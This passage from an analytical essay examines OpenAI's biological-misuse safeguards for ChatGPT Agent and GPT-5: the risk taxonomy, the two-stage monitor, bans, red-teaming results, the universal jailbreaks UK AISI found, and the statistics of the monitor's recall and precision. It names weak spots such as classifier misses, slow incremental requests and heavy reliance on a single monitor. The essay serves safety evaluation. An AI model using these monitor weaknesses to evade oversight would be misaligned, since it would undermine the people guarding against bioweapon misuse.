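| Biological Weaponization | help associated with weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use | refuse | block it |
| High Risk Dual Use Biology | practical help that gives meaningful uplift, whether the purpose is a vaccine or a threat | stay general and leave out actionable detail | block it |
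| Low Risk Dual Use Biology | general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | answer | show it |

Teran compares the categories to a traffic light, with red for weaponization, yellow for high-risk dual use and green for low-risk dual use. The comparison works for the topics people ask about, but yellow suggests that the user may proceed with care. Ordinary users cannot get help with red topics or detailed help with yellow ones, though the model can still discuss yellow topics in general terms.

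In June, OpenAI said it wanted to give high-level insights that help experts understand a topic while withholding enough detail to prevent misuse by novices. It considered step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting risky in the wrong hands, so it chose a cautious default for the general public. This default also limits the help legitimate scientists get, because the model cannot reliably distinguish experts from novices.

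OpenAI uses the same taxonomy to train the model, run the monitor and pick out accounts for human review. This keeps the layers consistent, but a badly drawn boundary would affect all of them. If the policy classed a dangerous kind of help as low risk, the model would learn to give it, the monitor would let it through and reviewers would have less reason to look. OpenAI concedes that experts disagree about where some boundaries should lie and that some high-risk content may get through as a result. It thinks unnecessary refusals are the more likely error because it wrote the policy conservatively.

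### How the monitor works

The monitor that OpenAI had described so briefly in April now received a fuller account. Two models check the traffic to and from the agent:

1. The topical classifier, a fast model, reads all Agent traffic and decides whether it concerns biology. Anything else needs no further biological check.
2. The reasoning monitor receives the biological content and compares it with the taxonomy. It decides which category, if any, the agent's response belongs to.
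3. The system shows the response or blocks it according to that category.

In each turn of a conversation, the system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output. Checking tool calls matters because an agent can gather information over many steps before it replies, and a monitor that scanned only the user's messages and the final output would miss those steps.

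A student might ask Agent to find out why some vaccines need boosters and to prepare slides explaining it. The topical classifier sends the conversation to the reasoning monitor, as it does with every biology question it recognizes, so this step doesn't indicate suspicion. The reasoning monitor classifies the content as Low Risk Dual Use Biology because it contains only general explanations, and the student gets the slides.

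A researcher's request for detailed help with a laboratory experiment on a virus is a harder case, because the project may be legitimate but the same help could serve someone making a weapon. If the model behaves as OpenAI trained it to, it explains the principles and leaves out the practical detail, so the reasoning monitor can classify the answer as low risk and allow it. If the model writes usable instructions instead, the monitor should classify the answer as High Risk Dual Use Biology and block it.

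OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), published in October with two open models based on the same method, explains how the reasoning monitor reaches its decisions. The internal tool, which OpenAI calls Safety Reasoner, takes the written policy and the content as input and reasons about how the policy applies to the content. A conventional classifier instead learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy behind the labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

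This lets OpenAI change the policy without training a new classifier, which is useful when someone finds a gap. The company often starts a launch with stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. But reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16 percent of all computing to safety reasoning, although it doesn't give a figure for Agent. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the open models when these reason directly from a policy, so the more flexible approach may be less accurate.

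The topical classifier keeps the expense down. If 30,000 of a million messages concerned biology, and the classifier passed on 45,000 to be safe, the reasoning monitor would have to read only 4.5 percent of the traffic. The reasoning monitor could clear the 15,000 or so false alarms. A miss by the topical classifier is more serious, since the reasoning monitor never sees the message. With invented figures of 98 percent recall for the classifier and 90 percent for the monitor on whatever reaches it, the pair would catch:

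Combined recall = 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88

The classifier therefore needs very high recall but can tolerate mediocre precision. Scanning at several points gives the system more than one chance to catch a harmful exchange, so recall could be higher for a whole conversation than for a single check.

Agent displays a running account of its work, and OpenAI acknowledges that disallowed information could appear there briefly before the system blocks the final answer. OpenAI considers it unlikely that this information would contain enough usable detail to cause harm.

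### Bans, police referrals and repairs

In addition to the monitor, OpenAI scans Agent conversations for policy violations, and its human reviewers include experts on biological threats. It bans people who try to use Agent to create a biological threat, and in extreme cases may notify the police. According to the June post, a blocked answer also triggers an automated review, with human review when needed, and OpenAI may investigate the user further.

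Account review could also catch a user who asks for slightly more detail each time, or who uses separate sessions to collect harmless pieces of information that become dangerous when combined. OpenAI rates this risk as low, based on a pre-launch test with novices.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* argues that bans are unlikely to work because an offender can use several accounts. OpenAI says it has measures to stop banned users from returning, but it does not describe them. Having to pay for each account probably helps a little, as do the launch limits of 40 Agent messages a month on the cheaper plans and 400 on the most expensive one, although customers on the cheaper plans could buy more. A determined attacker could afford the extra accounts and messages, so the value of a ban depends on how reliably OpenAI can link a new account to an old one.

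Teran asks how quickly OpenAI can detect and stop a malicious user, and calls this perhaps the most critical open question. OpenAI claims it will respond before severe harm occurs, which implies a deadline of weeks or months at most. As with o3, the company gave no figures for how long a review takes.

When someone finds a way around the safeguards, a rapid remediation team is supposed to fix it. Reports come from social media, a bug bounty and OpenAI's own monitoring of biological queries. The team checks whether it can reproduce the problem and whether the automated systems missed it. It can then patch those systems, revise the policy and the safety tests, or ask for the model to be retrained. This should work well against jailbreaks that people share openly, but if an attacker keeps one private, OpenAI would have to detect it from the attacker's use of the model.

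OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered outsiders $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get Agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a fresh conversation. The first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. The larger reward for a universal jailbreak reflects OpenAI's focus on that kind of attack.

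Researchers had to apply or be invited, and OpenAI vetted them. Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after launch, so the bounty could reveal flaws in the product but came too late to inform the decision to release it. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings. It is sensible to keep jailbreaks that work secret, but the agreement also prevents participants from telling the public how many they found. OpenAI later ran the same ten-question challenge for GPT-5, and by July 2026 it had made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

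### Access for vetted scientists

At launch, OpenAI was still building a trusted access programme to give vetted customers a less restricted version of Agent for legitimate research in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. This version would answer questions in the taxonomy's High Risk Dual Use Biology category in detail but still block Biological Weaponization content.

Before granting access, OpenAI considers the intended use and the applicant's biosafety and security controls. The applicant's security matters because an intruder who took over a trusted account would gain its privileges. OpenAI accepts that the system's safety would then depend partly on the participants, but calls the risk minimal given its strict conditions. It had not yet published those conditions in enough detail to answer Teran's question about how the vetting would admit qualified researchers and still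 keep the system secure. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a later programme in which the company offered to sponsor trusted developers' access to a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for work such as detecting outbreaks early and developing medical countermeasures.

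## ChatGPT Agent: how the safeguards were tested

Before launch, OpenAI compiled the Safeguards Report that a High designation requires, and its Safety Advisory Group found the protections sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary with selected results because the full report contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI tested the model's refusal training and the two parts of the monitor separately, on fixed sets of examples. It also had experts, novices and outside organizations try to get dangerous help from prototypes of the whole system.

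### What the model does without the filters

To test the refusal training, OpenAI used two sets of prompts. Experienced red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety wrote the first set while trying to get the model to give help that OpenAI had trained it to withhold. The second set resembled real traffic, but OpenAI had filtered it heavily to leave mainly dual-use and weapons questions. An answer counted as safe if it was a refusal or was too general to act on.

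| Prompts | Safe answers, o4-mini | Safe answers, ChatGPT Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by expert red teamers | 77.9% | 87.9% |
| Filtered to resemble risky real traffic | 90.5% | 96.9% |

The model's share of unsafe answers, measured without the other safeguards, fell from 22.1 to 12.1 percent on the experts' prompts and from 9.5 to 3.1 percent on the others. OpenAI presents the remaining unsafe answers as the cases where those safeguards are needed. Both sets consist of unusually difficult prompts, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures.

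OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It also compares Agent with o4-mini instead of o3, which is more closely related to Agent. It doesn't say whether it trained the release version on material from the same red-teaming campaign. If it did, the 87.9 percent would overstate how well the model handles attacks it hasn't seen.

### Two filters, two very different test sets

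OpenAI reported separate results for the monitor's two stages.

| Filter | What it has to pick out | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topical classifier | biology, among all conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | weaponization and uplifting dual-use content, among biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and answers that represented real traffic, with synthetic labels marking which ones concerned biology. It then set the classifier's cut-off so that recall would be at least 0.95. The high recall is therefore partly a result of that choice, which also lowered precision. For every 1,000 biological items, the classifier would pass on 960 and miss 40, and would also pass on about 340 non-biological items. The false alarms only use some computing time, and in ordinary traffic nearly all of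 the 40 misses would be harmless. The test did not measure whether the classifier also recognizes 96 percent of biological content when someone is trying to hide it.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of examples, all labelled by hand by biology experts. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were close to the boundary between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. The monitor missed about one in six of the examples it should have caught, and 35 percent of those it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI says it favored recall over precision and accepts that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

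OpenAI also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9 percent for both filters but does not define the term. The figure presumably means that the filters rarely fail technically, because it cannot describe their accuracy.

### Why 83.8 percent is not a decline

The monitor for o3 had a recall of 98.7 percent in April, so 83.8 percent looks like a step backwards. But the April figure in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* came from 309 conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe, and nobody had selected them because a monitor had failed on them. Suppose OpenAI had kept only the four conversations that o3's monitor missed and used them to test an improved version. If the new version caught three of the four, it would score 75 percent on that small set, even though its recall on the original 309 had risen:

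Recall = (305 + 3) / 309 = 0.997

Agent's test set also contained other examples, but including earlier misses would have lowered the score in the same way. The borderline cases made the set harder still. The two tests may also use different units. The April test counted whole conversations, which can give a monitor several chances to detect a problem, while OpenAI describes the July set as prompts and generated answers.

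None of this shows that the monitor improved. OpenAI could have tested Agent's monitor on the April conversations, but it published no such comparison.

### Why the two recalls cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the recalls of the two filters gives 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.80, which might suggest that the monitor as a whole catches 80 percent of dangerous content. For a single check, the correct calculation would be:

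Combined recall = (share of dangerous content that the classifier passes on) × (share of that content that the monitor then catches)

OpenAI published neither of these quantities. The classifier's 0.960 covers all biology content, most of it harmless, and dangerous content might be easier or harder to recognize. The monitor's 0.838 comes from examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, not from a sample of what the classifier passes to the monitor. The true figure could be well above 80 percent if most dangerous requests are easy to recognize, or below it if attackers learn which requests go undetected. Multiplying the two figures also ignores the fact that the system checks each turn at several points.

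Including the refusal training would make the calculation less reliable. The model failed on 12.1 percent of expert prompts and the monitor missed 16.2 percent of its hard examples. Multiplying these rates would suggest that about 2 percent of attacks get past both layers, but the rates come from different sets of attacks, and the two layers may not fail independently.

### When nearly every alarm is false

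The monitor's precision of 64.7 percent doesn't carry over to ordinary use either, because it depends on how much of the material is harmful:

Precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Prevalence is the share of conversations that are harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags. OpenAI published neither figure for real traffic, so both have to be assumed. If 1 in 1,000 biology conversations is harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, a recall of 0.838 gives:

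Precision = (0.001 × 0.838) / (0.001 × 0.838 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.077

Only about 8 percent of the alarms would be correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the assumed prevalence when recall and the assumed false-alarm rate stay the same.

| Assumed prevalence | Correct alarms per 100,000 conversations | False alarms per 100,000 conversations | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
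| 1 in 100 | 838 | 990 | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The true false-alarm rate may be higher or lower than the assumed 1 percent. If half of OpenAI's hard test set was dangerous, the published recall and precision imply that the monitor wrongly flagged 46 percent of the other half. Many of those were borderline cases, so the rate for routine biology questions should be much lower, but OpenAI has not disclosed it.

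A student would lose one answer in a hundred if each alarm only blocked an answer. Banning the user after each alarm would close the accounts of about 12 innocent users for every malicious one.

Repeated alarms are more informative. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users is malicious and seeks forbidden help in every conversation. If alarms are independent and the rates are as above, the odds that a user with two flagged conversations is malicious are:

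Odds = (1/999) × (0.838/0.01)² = 7.0

That is a probability of 88 percent, but alarms for the same person are unlikely to be independent. A virologist might set off the monitor every day for innocent reasons and would look more suspicious with each alarm. Someone who understands the work has to read the conversations, which is presumably why OpenAI includes biothreat experts among its reviewers.

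### Sixteen experts and 179 submissions

OpenAI also asked 16 members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside specialists, to look for universal jailbreaks and other tactics that malicious users might try. All had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards. They used a prototype of Agent with its tools, safety training and early versions of the filters. Each chose a scoring rubric based on one of the paths to a weapon in OpenAI's threat model and tried to earn as many points as possible.

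The experts made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been needlessly cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

The experts submitted conversations when they thought they had found something, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they made or how many hours they spent, so these results don't show a 9 percent success rate. The 16 submissions could have come from one person or from many. OpenAI also doesn't say whether any of them involved a universal jailbreak, which was the main thing the experts were looking for.

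OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 submissions or decided on review that the policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group. Where the policy allowed the content, answers that scored above the risk threshold on OpenAI's own rubric remained available to users. There may be a good explanation, such as a rubric that gave too many points for general knowledge, but the policy, which every layer enforces, could also have been too permissive.

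### Attacks from outside

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing Agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the defences but not all. It concluded that Agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

FAR.AI also noted that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Several layers of safeguards protect less if the system depends mostly on one of them, so OpenAI's description of the safeguards as defence in depth needs qualifying. FAR.AI still thought this monitoring was more robust than checking only the final answer, since the monitor could take the model's intent into account. The forty-hour test was also short, equal to one working week for one person, while OpenAI expects a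 real attacker to need weeks or months.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more time and better access, and it found more serious problems. It started with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds, the institute looked for attacks and OpenAI patched those the institute found. The institute identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of Agent. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven, but when it published the system card, it had not yet shared the updated system with the institute for further testing.

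The institute had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) explains that the institute could read the monitor's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy, and could use helpful-only versions of the model. OpenAI also switched off account bans during the tests. The institute's seven attacks in four rounds therefore don't show how quickly an outsider would succeed.

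The count is still evidence that the early safeguards had weaknesses of the kind OpenAI most wanted to prevent. OpenAI published only the total, but a breakdown by round would help to show whether the patches were working. If the institute found all seven attacks in the first two rounds, the system was probably getting much harder to break, whereas finding two in the last round would mean that more probably remained.

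OpenAI also gave early access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The CAISI findings on Agent that OpenAI published concern computer security, not biology. CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

### Two days of bans

OpenAI also used the red teaming to test its enforcement process. For two days, it sent the red teamers' traffic through the automated and human review it planned to use for customers. Every red teamer active in that period ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and OpenAI's staff reviewed and banned them all.

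This is a good result, since a process that missed people openly attacking the system would have been useless. But the test was easy in one respect, because everyone in it was someone the process was meant to catch. At launch, reviewers would have to find a few malicious users among many more biologists and students, and the trial did not measure how many innocent users would also be flagged for review. The red teamers also had no reason to behave like cautious attackers, who might send a few requests a week to avoid attention. OpenAI doesn't report how many red teamers were active or how long each ban took.

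A year later, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation that found hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which covers the same investigation, adds that some users received step-by-step answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to report them.

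The two articles show that OpenAI could find and remove such users, sometimes only after ChatGPT had answered. Neither article connects these requests to Agent, so they don't show that Agent's monitor failed.

### Could novices do better with Agent?

Of OpenAI's safeguard tests, its study of novices came closest to measuring uplift. OpenAI checked the method in a first wave with experienced red teamers who had no background in biosafety. For the second wave, a vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering fields other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to Agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes about creating biological threats, one with Agent and the other with search engines and other resources but no language model.

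The two quizzes, one about a toxin and one about a bacterium, each had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Graders could give partial credit for specificity and completeness. The table shows average scores with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Quiz | Without Agent | With Agent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

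OpenAI designed the study to detect what it called a large effect, a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly 23 points for the toxin quiz and 27 for the bacterium quiz. A d of 0.6 would therefore be a gain of about 14 points on the first and 16 on the second. The observed effects were much smaller:

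d (toxin) = (50.5 − 44.7) / 22.7 = 0.26

d (bacterium) = (36.9 − 37.8) / 27.1 = −0.03

OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for the toxin and 0.99 for the bacterium. It concluded that Agent did not have a large effect on participants' ability to answer the questions. A high p-value usually shows only that a study failed to find support for a claim, which can happen because the study was too small. But this test was one-sided, so subtracting each p-value from 1 gives the p-value for the opposite claim, that the effect is smaller than 0.6. The results are 0.05 for the toxin and 0.01 for the bacterium, so the evidence against a large effect is borderline for the toxin and strong for the bacterium.

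They don't rule out a smaller one. Combining the two intervals for the toxin quiz gives an approximate range for the true difference:

5.8 ± √(4.3² + 7.9²) = 5.8 ± 9.0, or −3.2 to 14.8 points

Agent's effect may have been anywhere from making people slightly worse at the task to raising their scores by a third. For the bacterium quiz, the range is about −13 to 11 points. Tests with groups of this size also often miss modest effects. If Agent's true effect on the toxin quiz were 0.3, half of what OpenAI planned for, a conventional two-sided test would find a significant difference only about 28 percent of the time.

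Average scores may also be the wrong measure, because the people who benefit most matter more for misuse than the average participant does. The intervals for the toxin quiz imply that scores had a standard deviation of 28 points with Agent and 14 without it. Some participants may therefore have benefited a lot while others gained nothing or did worse. This is only a possibility, because the bacterium quiz shows no such difference in spread and OpenAI did not publish the individual scores that could show whether this happened.

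It is also unclear why Agent made so little difference. The participants used a prototype of the product rather than a helpful-only model, so the safeguards may have blocked useful answers. Agent may also have offered little beyond what a search engine provides, or an hour may have been too short to benefit from it. A third group with a helpful-only version would have helped to separate these explanations, since a score of 80 percent in that group, for example, would have pointed to the safeguards. Without that group, the study shows only that novices gained little from Agent and its safeguards together under these conditions.

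OpenAI's threat model involves weeks or months of probing, but the participants had only one hour for each quiz, or four to six minutes per question. They were contractors, and OpenAI doesn't mention any reward for persistence. OpenAI reasonably describes the exercise as an imperfect proxy that provides "some additional reassurance".

OpenAI also cites the study's result as its reason for rating the risk of gradual leakage, over many requests or separate sessions, as low. The study is weak evidence for this, because an hour-long quiz gives people little opportunity to extract information that way.

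### Moderately robust, or a model for the industry

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* concluded from the test scores that the refusal training and the monitor were "moderately robust", but that sophisticated users might well be better at evading them than the test sets suggested. It also notes that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities red teamers found, so the published findings describe the system before those fixes, and it is unclear how hard it would be to find new vulnerabilities in the patched system.

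This is right, and it applies to the 16 submissions, the three partial vulnerabilities and the seven universal attacks. Fixing known problems makes a system safer, but only new attacks on the fixed version can show by how much. AI Lab Watch still rated OpenAI's work as similar in quality to that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and better than that of all other AI companies. It also considered misuse through a company's own service less dangerous than the theft of model weights.

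Teran, writing for NTI, was more favorable and called OpenAI's approach industry-leading. She praised the company for acting without definitive evidence of risk, publishing a detailed system card, bringing in outside red teamers, planning continuous monitoring, and holding a biodefence summit in July for government researchers and nonprofits. Her praise is mostly for OpenAI's process, while AI Lab Watch judged how well the safeguards performed, so the two assessments are compatible. Teran wrote that the real test would come in practice over the following months, and asked how robust the system would be against jailbreaking.

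OpenAI had partly answered both of them in its own statement of the remaining risk, where it relied on new universal jailbreaks being hard to find, on banning users and on fixing jailbreaks quickly. The two-day trial provides some evidence that the threat of bans works, at least against people who make no effort to hide. None of the published tests measured how quickly OpenAI could learn of and fix a jailbreak after launch.

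The 25 reports of needless caution and the monitor's many false alarms fit OpenAI's view that unnecessary refusals are the more likely error. But they don't show that dangerous content rarely gets through, since a filter can have high rates of both errors.

The most important claim, that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, had the least evidence at launch. The best evidence came in September, when OpenAI reported the UK institute's view of the safeguards at the end of a collaboration that continued through the release of GPT-5. In the institute's view, evading the full system by then took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An attacker without the institute's exemption from bans would probably have been banned before finishing. By this account, universal jailbreaks were still possible, and the protection depended on OpenAI acting on the flags in time.

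## GPT-5: the same safeguards extended to the API

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT Agent. In GPT-5, a router sends easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, and reused the threat model, taxonomy and two-stage monitor it had developed for Agent.

Only paying ChatGPT customers could use Agent at launch, but OpenAI also offered GPT-5 through its API (application programming interface), which lets developers build the model into their own products. OpenAI had never before released a model it treated as High through the API. Many GPT-5 users would now be customers of other companies, and OpenAI might know nothing about them.

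### A High rating in preparation for later updates

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It placed gpt-5-thinking "on the cusp" of that ability, as OpenAI had placed its models in February and April. The card gave a new reason for the High designation, which was "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". For Agent, OpenAI had instead argued that several small gains might already have added up to a dangerous capability.

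Readiness is a sensible reason to designate a model as High early. OpenAI had been working on its biological safeguards for more than a year, while a model update can follow within weeks. But early designation makes the High label less informative, because a model with the label isn't necessarily more capable than one without it.

SecureBio's results show that the label gave little information in this case. SecureBio ran each model ten times on each test. The table gives the average scores and the standard deviation across runs.

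| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking (treated as High) | o3 (below High) | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% ± 1.7 | 42.0% ± 0.9 | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% ± 1.8 | 44.8% ± 3.3 | none given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% ± 3.2 | 58.3% ± 2.1 | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% ± 1.3 | 49.2% ± 2.1 | 32.4% |
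| World Class Biology | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 44.1% ± 3.3 | none given |

On the main virology test, the gap between the models is about as large as chance would produce:

Standard error of the difference = √((1.7² + 0.9²) / 10) = 0.6 points

Difference = 42.0 − 41.4 = 0.6 points

o3's lead on the human pathogen test is nearly four standard errors, so it probably isn't luck, and the same is true to a lesser degree of GPT-5's lead on World Class Biology. Neither model is clearly ahead overall. Grok 4, a model from the rival company xAI, came within four points of gpt-5-thinking on three of the four tests that it took.

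SecureBio also tested helpful-only versions on longer tasks, some of which required tools. GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on two of them, slightly better on one and almost the same on another. The version intended for customers refused all of these prompts. On the question-and-answer tests, where refusals were rare, the helpful-only GPT-5 often scored lower than the customer version, by almost 11 points on the human pathogen test. The two versions were almost two weeks apart, so the cause is unclear, but helpful-only scores evidently don't always show the most that a system can do.

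OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. o3 still scored highest on the tacit knowledge test, and Agent scored highest on ProtocolQA, where every model remained below the median scientist. OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, which it built to avoid leaked answers. Scientists with PhDs wrote 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves, changing at least several steps of any that came from a publication. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result, and the model had to find and correct the mistake.

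Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI adopted their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as its indicative threshold. This improved on the o3 system card, which had not identified any score that would indicate High capability. But with only 12 people, the threshold depends on the scores of one or two of them. gpt-5-thinking scored highest of the models compared, but it beat o3 by only one percentage point, or one or two questions out of 156.

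On this evidence, OpenAI either rated o3 too low in April or was more cautious in August than its threshold required. OpenAI's explanation supports the second reading, since the company never claimed that gpt-5-thinking had crossed the threshold. The inconsistency had less practical effect because OpenAI had been running early versions of the High safeguards on o3 since at least June. But OpenAI had released o3 without the kind of Safeguards Report it prepared four months later for gpt-5-thinking, which was about equally capable.

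### Safe completions

OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-5 to handle dangerous requests. Earlier models learned to decide whether a prompt was acceptable, then either help as much as possible or refuse. OpenAI found this approach unreliable when users hid their intentions. It also works poorly for biology, because a dual-use question can be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail.

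Safe completions, the new method, train the model to judge its own answer instead of the user's intent. Roughly, the model learns to solve this problem:

Choose the answer y to prompt x that maximizes helpfulness(x, y), subject to y being allowed by the safety policy.

A graduate student might ask why a virus experiment keeps failing. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to guess whether the student is honest, and will sometimes be wrong. With safe completions, the model can explain the principles behind the experiment but leave out the steps needed to carry it out. That answer is still useful to an honest student but gives little help to a dishonest one. OpenAI still trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons.

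OpenAI reports that the method made answers safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and made the remaining failures less severe, while the model became substantially more helpful. This is an advantage over a system that can become safer only by refusing more.

The method depends on the model distinguishing general information from actionable detail, and experts dispute where that boundary lies. It could also produce more answers that are individually harmless but useful in combination. OpenAI again cites its study of novices as reassurance, but that study tested a prototype of Agent and provides little evidence about GPT-5's partial answers.

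### Finding the user behind a developer

OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT user who asks for dangerous information, but an API account belongs to a developer, whose product may have thousands of users. If one of them seeks help with a weapon, banning the developer would cut off everyone else, while doing nothing would leave that user free to continue. The developer could also be the one seeking help.

Its answer was a new field called safety_identifier, in which the developer sends a distinct code for each end user. The controls work roughly as follows:

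1. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information from a developer's product, it recommends that the developer use the field. It may revoke access if the developer declines.
2. Once the developer uses the field, signs of malicious use by an end user trigger automated and human review.
3. OpenAI may hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has checked them. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model is writing and interrupt it.
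4. OpenAI may ban the end user by rejecting all future requests that carry that person's code.

A tutoring company with 20,000 students could therefore keep its service running while OpenAI blocked one student's account. Holding back the whole answer is safer than interrupting it, because the user may already have seen part of an interrupted answer, but holding back delays every answer. Delaying answers only for flagged users is a reasonable compromise.

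The identifier's reliability depends on the developer who assigns it, so OpenAI looks for signs that developers themselves are trying to get around the safeguards. It can withhold output, review the account manually or suspend it. It may also require payment or identity information for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, and may restrict or deny access to developers who haven't supplied it. OpenAI says only that it "may" take most of these measures, and it doesn't report how many developers it checked or how many used the identifier field.

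Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep the model's answers. OpenAI still screens those answers for biological and chemical risk and can act when it finds something. But if someone discovered a new jailbreak, OpenAI could not search these customers' earlier answers to see whether anyone had already used it. Reviewers would also have less material for recognizing misuse that develops over weeks, the kind OpenAI considers most likely.

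The automated protections cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI does not list the fast gpt-5-main or the smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, among the covered models, presumably because it considers them less capable.

OpenAI also planned to extend the vetted access for scientists that it had announced with Agent to GPT-5, under the name Life Science Research Special Access Program. The programme had not opened when GPT-5 launched.

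### Better refusals, but no new scores for the monitor

OpenAI tested the refusal training on the same two sets of prompts it had used for Agent. The table shows the share of safe answers from the model without the monitor.

| Prompts | o3 | ChatGPT Agent | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by expert red teamers | 82.9% | 87.9% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Filtered to resemble risky real traffic | 89.9% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

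The share of unsafe answers fell from 17.1 percent with o3 to 7.9 percent with gpt-5-thinking on the experts' prompts, and from 10.1 to 4.3 percent on the other set. That is a large improvement between two models with similar knowledge of biology. Compared with Agent, gpt-5-thinking did better on the experts' prompts and slightly worse on the other set, but the slightly worse result could be noise because OpenAI again omits the number of prompts. Reusing a fixed set also makes the scores less convincing over time, because developers learn which prompts their models fail on.

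OpenAI reprinted Agent's recall and precision figures for the monitor. GPT-5 used the same two models to screen conversations, so the company "did not conduct additional testing on these mitigations". Red teamers did attack the complete system, but OpenAI did not remeasure how often the monitor caught dangerous content or flagged harmless content.

The earlier results arguably carry over to GPT-5, because the reasoning monitor compares text with a written policy, and dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whichever model writes them. If GPT-5's answers looked like Agent's, the old recall would be a fair estimate.

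But the topical classifier may perform differently on API traffic. Developers attach their own instructions to users' messages, and their software may send long documents, computer code or tables that look unlike a ChatGPT conversation. As an invented example, if recall fell from 96 percent on the test set to 90 percent on API traffic, the classifier would miss 10 of every 100 biological items instead of 4.

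Safe completions may also make the reasoning monitor's task harder, because a model that answers dual-use questions in general terms produces more text near the line between low-risk and high-risk biology. Borderline cases were among the hard examples on which the monitor made many of its errors. A biotechnology company's product would also send far more legitimate biology content than ChatGPT does, so the same false-alarm rate would interrupt its customers much more often.

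OpenAI could have resolved much of this uncertainty with a labelled sample of API conversations, perhaps from its earlier models. Without one, ChatGPT Agent's scores are a reasonable starting estimate for GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but a weaker one for the API.

### Experts against GPT-5

OpenAI ran three red-teaming campaigns on biological weapons. In all three, the model could browse the web and run code, and a prototype of the monitor was active. In the first, people with a PhD or working towards one tried to create harmful conversations and compared answers from GPT-5 and o3. They judged GPT-5's answer safer 60.0 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 53.2 to 66.9 percent.

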